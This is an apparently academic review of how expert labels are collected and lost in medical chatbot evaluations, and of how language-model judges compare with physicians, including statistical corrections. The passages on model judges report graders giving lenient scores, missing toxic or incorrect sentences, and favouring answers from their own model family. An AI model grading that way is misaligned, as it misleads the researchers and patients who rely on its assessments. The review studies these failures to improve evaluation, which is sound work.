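Two evaluations each collected 8,640 labels. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists grade 360 answers on eight criteria. *LLMs as Medical Safety Judges* (Diekmann, Fensore and colleagues, 2025) comes from a project in which doctors graded 1,080 answers on eight criteria, with one doctor per answer. Both evaluations required 1,080 readings, so they should have taken similar amounts of expert time.

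One label per answer covers three times as many answers, but it would have hidden the psychiatrists' conflict over disclaimers.

Diekmann and colleagues later filled in the missing opinions by having three more graders with medical degrees label 720 answers each, so that every answer had three labels per criterion. All three labels matched in 66.3% of cases, and at least two matched in 95.8%. The researchers used the median as the final label. If each grader was equally likely to be the odd one out, the final label differed from the first doctor's in about 13% of cases, though those original labels had looked as reliable as the rest.

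Weilnhammer and colleagues chose to cover more exchanges rather than collect several ratings of each. From the 6,329 exchanges in their simulated conversations, they selected 375, spread across different chatbots, users and levels of risk. The 27 doctors graded these in 31 sessions; 270 exchanges got one rating, 97 got two and 8 got three. The fees came to about $2,000. Having three doctors rate all 6,329 exchanges would have cost about $78,000 at the same price per rating.

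The design covers many situations but provides little information about any one exchange. Most exchanges (72%) have only one rating, and the intraclass correlation for a single doctor was 0.31. Only 104 have ratings from two different doctors.

In *Language-dependent variation in observed mechanistic performance of web-enabled large language models*, Hu, Mei and colleagues (2026) collected two ratings for each of 480 answers, which came from five chatbots answering 24 immunology questions in four languages. Twenty senior clinicians, all with at least ten years of experience, finished the 960 ratings within a week, and no scores were missing.

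Hu and colleagues gave each language its own panel of clinicians. Eight clinicians shared the answers in Simplified Chinese and rated 30 each, while the only two Japanese-language experts rated 120 each. Every clinician rated all five chatbots' answers to a question, so the comparison between chatbots is fair. But nobody rated answers in two languages, so a low average in Japanese could reflect strict graders rather than worse answers. The researchers therefore rescaled each clinician's scores to an average of zero. They could then test whether a chatbot ranked higher in one language than in another, but not whether all the chatbots were worse in Japanese.

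*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* describes a larger project, in which ten physicians split the grading of 3,800 questions with five short answers each. All ten graded a common set of 200 questions. Two of the nine main graders graded each remaining question, and the tenth physician stepped in when they disagreed. This took about a quarter of the 190,000 labels needed for all ten to grade every answer, and the common set still showed how each physician compared with the others. Even so, each main grader had to judge 5,000 answers.

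Other teams grade only a sample of the questions. In *Evaluating the appropriateness and safety of generative AI in delivering lifestyle guidance*, five heart-rhythm specialists received 20 of 66 questions, drawn at random within topics such as diet and exercise. Each question came with four answers to grade on ten criteria. A random sample is representative on average, but it can easily miss rare dangers. If one of the 66 questions produced a dangerous answer, the specialists had about a 30% chance of seeing it.

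Researchers can also divide the criteria among reviewers. *Quality, Empathy, and Readability of AI Chatbot Responses to the Survivorship Needs*, a study of chatbot advice for young people with melanoma, assigned a different pair of reviewers to each domain. The researchers acknowledge that this may produce systematic differences between domains. A chatbot may score better for quality than for empathy because the empathy reviewers were stricter. The researchers also didn't calculate an agreement statistic, although they had two scores for every answer and the calculation would have required no more expert time.

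Most panels are small enough for such choices to matter a lot. According to the tables in Yang and colleagues' review of 71 studies, 22 studies used one or two graders, 25 used three to five, and 21 used six or more. The other three did not describe their panels clearly. In a panel of two, a single missing label leaves an answer with one opinion and no measure of agreement.

### Answers that never reach a grader

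Graders never see some answers because patients decline to share their conversations. *Personalizing prostate cancer education for patients using an EHR-Integrated LLM agent* tested a chatbot that draws on patients' own health records. Three clinicians graded 85 exchanges from real conversations, but three patients declined to share theirs. If they refused because they had asked about something private, such as sexual function, the clinicians saw too few of the questions that call for the most tact.

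Technical limits can remove answers too. Bologna and colleagues asked their two language models for no more than 270 words and also cut off the output at 300 tokens. English text usually needs more tokens than words, so an answer within the word limit could still exceed the token limit. Four of Llama's 100 answers ended mid-sentence, and the researchers dropped them from the analysis.

Dropping the broken answers was reasonable because the researchers' own setting had caused the fault. In a finished product, patients would see such answers, so removing them from a test would make the chatbot look better than it is. Unless the researchers also remove the other answers to those four questions, those answers stay in the averages, and Llama gets a small advantage if the questions were unusually hard.

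### Labels that graders don't give

A grader may leave a spreadsheet cell blank because they ran out of time, didn't know the answer, found the conversation upsetting, thought the criterion didn't apply or overlooked the box. These reasons require different corrections, and researchers can tell them apart only if the form has a field for the reason.

Lack of expertise is the best-documented reason for missing labels. Physicians in the German study could choose "abstain" if they lacked the knowledge to judge an answer, and they did so more often on questions they considered harder. The final label was the majority among those who did not abstain, so when one of the two physicians assigned to a question abstained, the other could decide the final label alone. This was most likely to happen on difficult questions, where a second opinion is most valuable.

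An abstention is still better than a guess. The same physicians rated each question's difficulty, so an analyst can compare chatbots separately on easy and hard questions and check whether the missing labels affect the results.

*Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026) instead gives doubt a score. Psychiatrists rated whether an answer was accurate, complete and safe, with 1 for "disagree", 2 for "unsure" and 3 for "agree". Two psychiatrists who are unsure whether an answer is safe give it an average of 2, and so do two who are certain but contradict each other. A reader can't tell from the average whether the answer needs a better-informed grader or an adjudicator. The scale also leaves no gaps in the data, even where a grader had no opinion.

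"Not relevant" ratings differ from other missing labels because they can be real judgements. Bentley and colleagues counted 160 of them out of 1,350 ratings (11.9%) in their test of responses to suicide risk. Their form entered four at once whenever a clinician found no sign of risk, so the total is consistent with 40 such cases. An analyst who treated the 160 as ordinary missing data would be estimating scores for something the clinician had judged absent.

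There is less evidence on distress. Graders of mental health chatbots may have to read many conversations about suicide and self-harm, and some could skip the most distressing ones. The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study rated all 360 answers, including those about suicide, which shows that experienced clinicians can get through such material but not that students or crowd workers would. If graders did skip these conversations, labels would be missing where an unsafe reply could do the most harm.

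### When a grader stops early

Graders also stop because of a new job, an illness or a missed deadline. The damage depends on the order in which they grade. If a team lists all of chatbot A's answers before chatbot B's, most of the missing labels will be for B.

Bologna and colleagues' arrangement limits this damage, although they designed it for other reasons. They divided the work into batches of nine answers. A batch took about 36 minutes to label by whole answer and 69 minutes by sentence. They put all three answers to a question in the same batch, to spare the physicians from switching topics, and gave each physician the questions in a different random order. If a physician had quit after ten batches, only complete questions would have been missing, so no chatbot would have lost more labels than another. The missing questions would also have differed between physicians.

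Losing a grader can waste a lot of finished work. Suppose three physicians are each to grade the same 1,000 answers and one leaves after 400. If the researchers keep only the answers with all three labels, they discard 600 answers that the other two physicians have already graded. At 239 seconds each, those 1,200 gradings took about 80 hours.

The researchers could keep the 600 answers and use the two remaining labels for each. Without a third yes-or-no label, the two can tie. If they disagree on a fifth of the answers, 120 will need a tie-breaking label. A new physician could grade those 120 in about eight hours, a tenth of the grading time lost under the other option.

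### Labels and answers removed afterwards

Researchers sometimes remove labels because they distrust the grader. Weilnhammer and colleagues decided in advance to exclude any grader whose ratings of concern barely varied (a standard deviation below 0.5 on a 10-point scale), since that person might be clicking without reading. They also planned to exclude anyone who had seen too narrow a range of exchanges. No grader met either condition, so they kept all 488 ratings.

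Setting the rule beforehand prevents researchers from removing graders whose scores they dislike, but the rule can still exclude the wrong people. The psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study who gave nearly every answer a 2 for boundaries had a standard deviation of about 0.5 on that criterion, though on a shorter scale. A check on variation alone would not distinguish a grader applying a firm clinical standard from an inattentive one.

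In other cases, graders vote to remove a question. *Aloe-Vision* (2026), which presents a medical model that answers questions about images, let four experts mark test questions as ambiguous. It removed the three questions that at least two experts had marked, which left 105. Each remaining question got between two and four assessments, because not every expert graded every question.

A rule that requires two votes to remove a question is much harder to satisfy with two graders than with four. Suppose each expert has a 50% chance of noticing that a question is unclear. Two graders would both notice, and so remove the question, in 25% of cases. With four graders, at least two would notice in 69% of cases. Faulty questions are therefore more likely to survive where there are fewer graders. If half the votes were enough in both groups, two graders would remove the question in 75% of cases, but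 a single mistaken vote could then remove a sound one.

### Small gaps that remove many answers

Even a low rate of missing labels can remove a large share of the answers if the analysis needs a complete set for each. If every label has the same chance *q* of being missing, independently of the rest, the share of answers with at least one gap is

1 − (1 − *q*)^(graders × criteria)

| Labels planned per answer | 1% of labels missing | 2% missing | 5% missing |
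|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (three graders, one criterion) | 3% of answers lost | 6% | 14% |
| 9 (three graders, three criteria) | 9% | 17% | 37% |
| 24 (three graders, eight criteria) | 21% | 38% | 71% |

A long rubric therefore takes more time to apply and makes it more likely that a missing score will disqualify the whole answer. Analysing each criterion separately avoids most of this data loss, because a missing score for empathy then does not affect the results for accuracy.

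Real gaps tend to cluster, so the loss is smaller than the formula predicts. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) shows this with unusually full figures, although its three annotators rated items from psychological questionnaires, not chatbot answers. Each annotator was asked to rate 300 items on six dimensions, which would have produced 5,400 ratings in total, and the researchers received 5,386. The 14 missing ratings were in eight items, and six of the missing ratings came from one annotator who left an entire item blank.

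Only 0.26% of the ratings were missing, but this left eight items (2.7%) incomplete. If the gaps had been scattered at random, they would have affected nearly 14 items. The paper states how many ratings the researchers planned and received, and where the gaps were. It also says that the averages use all available ratings, and it identifies the 292 complete items for anyone who prefers to analyse only those.

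The number of labels received is hard to interpret without the number planned. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) compared three experts' labels with automated grades on 108 answers, nine for each of 12 patient cases. The comparison used 6,075 "valid" pairs, and the researchers calculated each expert's agreement from the pairs available for that expert. This wording suggests that some pairs were missing, but three experts would also produce exactly 6,075 pairs with no gaps if the 12 cases had 225 criteria in total. The number of pairs the researchers expected would show whether any were missing.

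### How often researchers report the gaps

Reviews of published evaluations give little idea of how common missing labels are. Yang and colleagues recorded who the graders were, what they judged and which scales they used, but not whether the graders supplied every planned label. The categories of limitations they describe from the 71 studies include subjective judgements, too few graders and inconsistent criteria, but not missing labels. Perhaps few labels went missing, but it is at least as likely that few researchers thought the gaps worth mentioning.

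Bologna and colleagues looked at 14 earlier studies in which experts graded medical answers. Only four reported how closely the graders agreed, and only one released the labels. Without the labels, readers can't count how many are missing or test whether handling the missing ones differently would change the result.

In *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024) reviewed 142 studies and found weaknesses in the reliability and generalisability of human grading. They also noted that the reporting guidelines then in use for medical AI did not specifically cover human evaluation of language models. They proposed a procedure that covers planning, grading and adjudication, and a final review of the scores.

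Studies often report one part of the process well but give little detail about another. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for providing sexual health information* describes how three sexual health physicians and the research team agreed on definitions for five measures before grading, and then used a consensus process. There were 800 answers, 600 from chatbots and 200 from nurses. If each physician graded all of them at the pace of Bologna and colleagues' panel, the work took about 53 hours per person within two months. With that workload, readers need to know how many labels were finished as well as how the measures were defined.

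None of the evaluations above reports a jointly written rubric, cross-review, a count of missing labels and a test for perception bias all together. A study that combined all four could show how grader bias and missing labels interact, for example whether graders who dislike a chatbot's style also skip more of its answers.

Newer guidelines may help. Zhong and colleagues followed CHART, a guideline meant to make studies of chatbot health advice more transparent. The nine supplementary files for *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* include the completed checklist, the prompts, a clean record of the chatbots' answers, a log of the queries and a description of the graders. A reader can use the answers and the query log to check whether any answers disappeared between collection and analysis. To find missing labels, the reader also needs the individual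 scores.

An evaluation can follow a guideline and still have no expert labels. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026), which tests how well AI agents summarise medical evidence, follows both CHART and TRIPOD-LLM, a guideline for medical studies of language models. Language models did all the grading for the first release, and the abstract makes clear that no physician had graded an answer by then. Gumus had set aside 52 answers for physicians to grade and recorded digital fingerprints of them, so that any later change or substitution would show. When the physicians' grades appear, readers will be able to use this record to check whether any of the 52 are missing.

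## Using fewer expert labels

Most teams want some expert labels but would like to need fewer. Grading only some sentences or using a planned incomplete design helps a little, but experts still do all the grading. Teams reduce expert grading more by handing it to a model or to students, keeping experts for contested answers, or using a small sample of expert labels to correct a cheaper grader. Each of these methods can leave mistakes that a full expert panel might have caught.

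### Model judges against experts

A model judge is a language model that grades another model's answers, often with the same rubric that people use. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, found 134 health studies that had used one by February 2026. In the studies that compared the judge with experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied a lot by task.

*CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) took 100 questions from an online counselling forum, each with one answer from a therapist and one each from GPT-4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A hundred mental health professionals graded the answers, with five grading each one, and nobody told them that AI had written some of them. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.72 to 0.83 depending on the criterion, far higher than for the three psychiatrists. This may be partly because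 the answers differed more in quality. The therapists' answers averaged 2.60 for overall quality, and Llama 3.3's averaged 4.29.

The researchers then had at least eight models, including GPT-5, grade the same answers. Most of these judges gave higher scores than the experts did, and often gave the chatbots full or nearly full marks for factual consistency. All of them gave the lowest possible toxicity scores, even where experts had flagged something harmful. When asked to pick out bad sentences, most judges missed all the toxic or incorrect ones that at least two experts had marked.

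The evidence that judges also rank chatbots wrongly is weaker. The main example is that the judges rated Gemini 1.5 Pro above GPT-4 for overall quality, while the experts rated it below. But the experts' averages were practically tied, at 3.26 and 3.28. The missed sentences are more worrying, because adjusting an average can't recover them.

The German study with ten physicians, *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, is more favourable to the model judges. Physicians and nine model judges marked short answers to exam-style questions in its dataset, MedQADE, as correct or incorrect. GPT-5.4 Mini agreed with the physicians' consensus (kappa 0.62) about as well as pairs of physicians agreed with each other (0.61), so it might seem as good as a physician.

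That comparison favors the judge, because a consensus contains less random error than one person's labels and is easier to agree with. The researchers also compared each physician with the consensus of the other nine, which gave an average of 0.71. GPT-5.4 Mini fell somewhat short of that, while Gemini 3 Flash came close at 0.69. The weakest judge, the small model Gemma 3 4B, reached 0.33.

The judges abstained much less often than the physicians. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two judges that agreed most closely with the physicians, abstained on none of the 19,000 answers. The kappa figures don't penalise this because they leave out abstentions. A judge that never abstains leaves no missing labels, but this makes it harder to tell which labels are guesses.

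Judges have also done well on narrow safety questions. In the psychosis study by Reese and colleagues, where the human graders' kappa was 0.80, Gemini's kappa with the human consensus was 0.75, Qwen's was 0.68 and Kimi's was 0.56. A majority vote of the three did no better than Gemini alone, at 0.74. The vote's kappa on single criteria ranged from 0.97 for "No Referral" to 0.34 for "Embellishes", so the overall figure would mislead anyone who cares mainly about "Embellishes". *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a judge separately on each criterion for this reason. It cites a study by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria.

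In two other projects, a jury of several models agreed with experts at least as closely as other experts did. The jury in *PatientAgentBench* (2026) came within one point of a clinician's score 79% to 93% of the time, depending on the criterion. For triage quality, the figure was 84%, compared with 63% between two clinicians. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury agreed with the expert panels' scores more closely than a second human panel did. However, the second panel rescored only 30 cases, while the comparison with the jury used 300.

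If experts hardly agree with each other, a judge can agree with them equally well and still be unreliable. *DischargeBench* (2026) describes its judge's agreement with physicians on the quality of conversations as comparable to the physicians' agreement with each other. But the physicians' rank correlation, measured on 20 shared cases, has a 95% interval of −0.09 to 0.49, so they may not have agreed on the ranking at all.

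Agreement with experts can also be defined in a way that is easy to meet. In *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text*, Chen, Wen and Zulkernine report that GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time when comparing medical summaries. But all the experts agreed only 19% of the time, and when they disagreed, at least two verdicts counted as matches. If the possible verdicts were A, B and a tie, a judge choosing at random would match some expert at least 60% of the time.

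### Newer judges and lenient grades

Many of the MedQADE judges are small, fast models. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash as judges. These models are stronger, but still older than the best models of December 2026. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and had these four models answer. The same models then judged whether each answer dealt properly with the missing information, for example by asking for it.

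Two independent clinicians graded 50 of the 200 answers. One approved 52% and the other 70%, with a kappa of 0.47 between them. The four judges approved 66% to 84%. All were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other one. How much too generous the judges are therefore depends on which clinician is right. The test was also small and somewhat artificial, because the 50 answers came from only 33 prompts, 24 of which broke off in the middle of a word.

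| Study | Agreement between people | Best judge with people |
|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* | kappa 0.71 (one physician with the other nine) | 0.69 |
| Reese and colleagues | kappa 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Afrasyab | kappa 0.47 | 0.55 with the stricter clinician, 0.45 with the other |
| *PatientAgentBench*, quality of triage | 63% within one point | 84% |

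Judges may also favour their own answers. In the German study, four of the five judges that graded their own answers passed them 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did. A judge that is lenient towards all answers would produce the same gap, so Afrasyab adjusted for general leniency. GPT-5.5 approved its own answers 16 points more often than the other judges did, and the adjustment reduced this gap to about 11 points. Chance could explain the remaining gap for GPT-5.5 alone, but across all four judges some preference for models from the same company remained (p = 0.04).

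The ranking also depended on the judge. GPT-5.5 came second of the four chatbots when it was the only judge and third when the whole panel voted. Teams can avoid this problem by not using a model as the only judge of its own answers or those of a closely related model.

*AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (Baek, Hur and Kim, 2026) found that without a patient-specific rubric, judges separated good answers from weak ones less well, and their average scores bunched between 74 and 78 out of 100.

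### Sending experts only the contested answers

Instead of trusting a judge on everything, a team can run several and give experts the answers on which they disagree. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used this idea to improve a rubric for labelling what maths tutors say to students. Six models from different companies, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled 6,595 remarks with an early version of the rubric, which had 30 possible labels. The researchers measured disagreement on each remark as

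*D* = −Σ *p*_c log₂ *p*_c / log₂ *n*

where *p*_c is the share of models that chose label *c* and *n* is the number of models. *D* is 0 if all six models agree and 1 if they choose six different labels. If they split three against three, it is 0.39.

The researchers selected 120 contested remarks that covered many different confusions between labels. Two education experts each labelled 60 of them without seeing the models' labels and wrote a reason for every choice. This took each expert just under three hours. GPT-5.6 Sol then rewrote the rubric using the experts' labels and reasons, and the six models applied it to 4,032 other remarks.

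With the new rubric, the models' combined labels matched the experts' on 64.9% of remarks, compared with 53.4% with the early rubric and 57.8% with one that the experts had refined over six months. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the rubric without help from experts, the match rate was 53.1%, about the same as with the early rubric. This is consistent with Han and Kim's finding that clearer clauses don't necessarily make judges agree more with people.

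The gain is impressive for six hours of expert time, but the study had no group in which experts labelled 120 random remarks, so it can't show how much of the gain came from choosing contested ones. By their own estimate, the experts had already spent about 300 hours each on the project, which probably helped them write useful reasons. There were only two experts, and the test used their own labels as the standard.

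He et al. used the contested cases to improve instructions. Using them to score a chatbot risks leaving shared errors unchecked, as does adjudicating only people's disagreements. Models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. If errors were independent, three judges that were each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no labels would all be wrong on only one answer in a thousand.

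In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

Automated judges also repeat each other's grading errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that three language models each repeated 80 or 81 of the 84 errors made by another judge. Some of these may be mistakes in the human labels, though. Of the 72 errors in datasets with several human raters per item, only 10 were on items where the raters all agreed.

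In the counts Afrasyab published, the stricter clinician rejected 24 of the 50 answers. The four judges disagreed on 13 answers, and the clinician rejected 10 of those. The clinician also rejected the 6 answers that all four judges rejected and 8 that all four approved. A team that sent this clinician only the 13 contested answers would have saved 37 labels but passed those 8, a third of the answers the clinician considered unacceptable.

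A single judge can also act as a filter, with experts reading only the answers it flags. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama 3.3, the medical model OpenBioLLM and an August 2025 version of GPT-5 Mini could find medical answers that leave out something important. The judges scored a random complete answer above a random incomplete one between 49% and 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers.

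Even when an answer was incomplete according to both a judge and the reference labels, the two fully matched on what was missing in only 24.6% of cases. The judges may be somewhat better than these figures suggest, because the reference labels also have problems. GPT-4.1 produced the HealthBench labels by applying physicians' criteria. In the other dataset, MedExpert, Cecil and Freedman's adjudicators overturned many of the clinicians' error labels that they checked.

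Filtering worked much better in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), which covers translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. A panel of models flagged about 287 of 500 passages, and 64.5% of the flags were correct. Someone who reviewed only the flagged passages would find 185 of the 190 errors (97.4%) that a human grader had marked. Translation may be easier to filter because a judge can compare each passage with the original, whereas nothing in a medical answer shows that a warning is missing.

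As with human graders, the safeguard is to have an expert label a random sample of the uncontested answers. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) describes a check of three judges on 500 answers to questions about medical images. An expert labelled all 55 answers on which the judges disagreed, all 35 that they unanimously accepted, and a random 35 of the 410 that they unanimously rejected. An estimated rate for all 500 answers has to count each of those last 35 about 12 times. Without these weights, the contested answers would be overrepresented.

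### Training students to grade

Students cost less than specialists and, unlike models, can ask a physician what a criterion means. Soni and Demner-Fushman had three medical students, from a pool of 26, grade each of their 2,800 answers. A physician reviewed each student's first five gradings, correcting obvious mistakes but leaving reasonable differences of opinion alone. These reviews covered 130 of the 8,400 gradings, or less than 2%.

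The students did not agree closely. Fleiss' kappa was 0.35 for whether an answer addressed the question, 0.22 for its use of the patient's notes and 0.16 for its use of general medical knowledge. Rare labels may have lowered the last two figures. All three students gave the same label for use of the notes 66% of the time. Merging "partially" with "yes" raised kappa for addressing the question to 0.55, so many of those disagreements were about degree.

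Labels like these can be good enough to rank 28 systems, because errors average out over 100 cases per system. They are less useful for deciding whether a particular answer is dangerous. No panel of practising clinicians graded the same answers, so the study can't show what the students missed. In Cecil and Freedman's project, students were better than medical professionals at catching errors, but students with similar training may share the same gaps.

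Experts can also write reference answers instead of grading each system's answers. Clinicians had written one reference answer for each of the 100 cases, and Soni and Demner-Fushman used software to measure how closely each system's answers resembled them. When systems were ranked on whether they addressed the question, the best measure's ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.56 with the students' ranking, meaning that the two rankings put about 78% of pairs of systems in the same order.

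That is useful for a first comparison, but the result depends heavily on the reference text. When the software used sentences from the patient's notes instead, some measures tended to reverse the ranking. Similarity is also a poor test of safety, because one wrong dose hardly changes the score.

### Correcting a judge with a small expert sample

If experts label a random sample of the answers that a judge has graded, researchers can estimate the judge's average error and remove it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to do this and get valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about the judge's accuracy. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) confirms that their method gives valid intervals and shows that some earlier methods do so only under very strong assumptions.

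For a pass rate, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the estimator is

corrected rate = judge's mean on all answers + mean of (expert label − judge's label) on the sample

Suppose a judge passes 90% of 1,000 answers. On a random 100 of them, it passes 91% and the experts pass 79%. The experts' pass rate is 12 percentage points lower, so the corrected rate is 90 − 12 = 78%. Equivalently, the correction lowers the experts' 79% by one point, 79 − (91 − 90) = 78%, because the judge's higher pass rate on the sample suggests that those answers were slightly better than the full set.

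*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance for a pass/fail judge, and its square root is the standard error:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + *v*/*n*)

Here *p* is the judge's pass rate, *N* is the number of answers it graded, *n* is the number that experts labelled, and *v* is the variance of the gap between expert and judge. For yes-or-no labels, *v* is the share of answers on which they disagree minus the square of the average gap.

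Suppose the experts failed 14 answers that the judge had passed, and passed 2 that it had failed. Then *v* = 0.16 − 0.12² = 0.1456, and the standard error is √(0.00009 + 0.001456), or 3.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 70% to 86%. The formula assumes that the expert sample is separate from the 1,000 answers. Here they overlap, but this changes the standard error by only about 0.1 percentage points.

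The judge's grades add little precision. The 100 expert labels alone would give 79% with a standard error of 4.1 points, compared with 3.9 for the corrected figure. Having the judge grade a million more answers would only reduce that error to 3.8, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small expert sample. The uncorrected 90% has a standard error below one point, but it is about 12 points too high by the experts' standard.

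A better judge saves more expert time. If the experts had failed only 3 answers that the judge passed and passed 1 that it failed, the standard error would be 2.2 points, about the same as with 220 expert labels and no judge. A bad judge can increase the error. With 20 disagreements in one direction and 8 in the other, the standard error would be 5.2 points, and the team would do better to use the 100 expert labels alone.

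The correction applies only to the kind of answers in the sample. Since judges may favour some chatbots over others, a team comparing two chatbots needs experts to label a random sample of answers from each. The judge must also stay the same throughout. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, warns that providers change their models without notice and sometimes withdraw them mid-study. A gap measured on the old version is weak evidence of the gap on the new one.

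The sample has to be random because the team uses its gap to estimate the gap across all 1,000 answers. If the team sent the experts only contested answers, the gap would describe only those answers. Missing labels cause the same problem. Suppose that, of the 14 answers that the judge passed and the experts would fail, the experts skip 7 that take too long to check. On the remaining 93 answers, the judge passes 84 and the experts pass 79, so the gap shrinks to −5.4 points and the corrected rate rises from 78% to about 85%.

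The method also doesn't correct the experts' own bias, because it treats their labels as the truth. If the experts' pass rate is 5 points too high, the corrected rate will also be 5 points too high, apart from sampling error. The effect can be large. In Afrasyab's data, GPT-5.5 approved 84% of all 200 answers and 84% of the 50 that the clinicians graded. If those 50 were a random sample, correcting the judge with the stricter clinician's labels would give 52%, and using the other clinician's labels would give 70%. The confidence interval for each figure would be valid for that clinician's opinion but wouldn't account for the possibility that the clinician was wrong.
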